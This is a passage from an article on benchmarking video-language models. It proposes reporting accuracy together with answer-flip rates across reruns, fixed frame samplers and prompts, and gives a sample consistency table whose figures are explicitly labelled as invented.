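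Brkic and colleagues favor a standard sampler for each benchmark, and have published their code and the frames they selected. A shared sampler makes comparisons fairer but can lower some models' scores. Brkic and colleagues capped the number of frames at 96 because that was the most their smallest model could handle. With that cap, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 60.9% on Video-MME, compared with about 62% when it could use 256 frames. A benchmark could publish two scores, one with the shared sampler and one with settings the model's developer chooses.

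The NIST draft suggests considering results for individual questions, and the Princeton researchers want evaluators to add the variation between runs. Paruchuri and colleagues note that keeping answers from several orders also lets researchers later test rules for voting or declining to answer without running the model again. But a very accurate model's published answers are close to an answer key, and they could end up in another model's training data. Publishing only whether each answer was correct and whether it changed would reduce this risk.

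Paruchuri and colleagues propose reporting a flip rate next to accuracy, and Cao and colleagues propose treating the stability of generated text as a separate, complementary part of evaluation. MMBench and Video-MME-v2 instead combine several answers into one score. Reporting consistency separately is the better default for most benchmarks because it shows whether a model is inaccurate, inconsistent or both, and keeps the accuracy score comparable with earlier results.

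### A minimal report

A benchmark could add a useful consistency test for about 1.7 times the cost of an ordinary run. The evaluator would run all 2,700 questions once, choose 500 by drawing whole videos at random, and run those 500 four more times, changing at most one thing each time. The published report would need to include:

- the exact model version, the dates of the test and the decoding settings
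- the number of frames, their size and the formula for their positions
- the full prompt and the rule for extracting answers
- accuracy on the whole benchmark, with an interval that allows for several questions per video
- the share of answers that changed in each extra run, with the number that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right
- a file with the result for each question

The results of the extra runs fit in a small table. The numbers here are invented and describe a model that got 310 of the 500 questions right the first time. The margins of error assume the questions are independent.

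| Second run | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 3% ± 1.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Options shuffled separately for each question | 25% ± 3.8 | 48 | 45 |
| Frames moved by half a step | 19% ± 3.4 | 36 | 34 |
| Video removed | 55% ± 4.4 | 170 | 50 |

The first row shows how much answers differ when the same test is run again. Compared with that baseline, shuffling the options adds about 22 points of disagreement and moving the frames adds about 16. Accuracy changes by less than one point in both cases. The last row is a control with the video removed. Accuracy falls from 62% to 38%, which shows that the model uses the video. If removing the video changed few answers, low disagreement in the rows above would not be a reason to trust the model.

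The table has no row for rewording, because rewordings written by a program must be checked for fairness. The benchmark's maintainers could write and check one alternative wording for each of the 500 questions. Every later evaluation could reuse these wordings, which would require 500 more passes per model.
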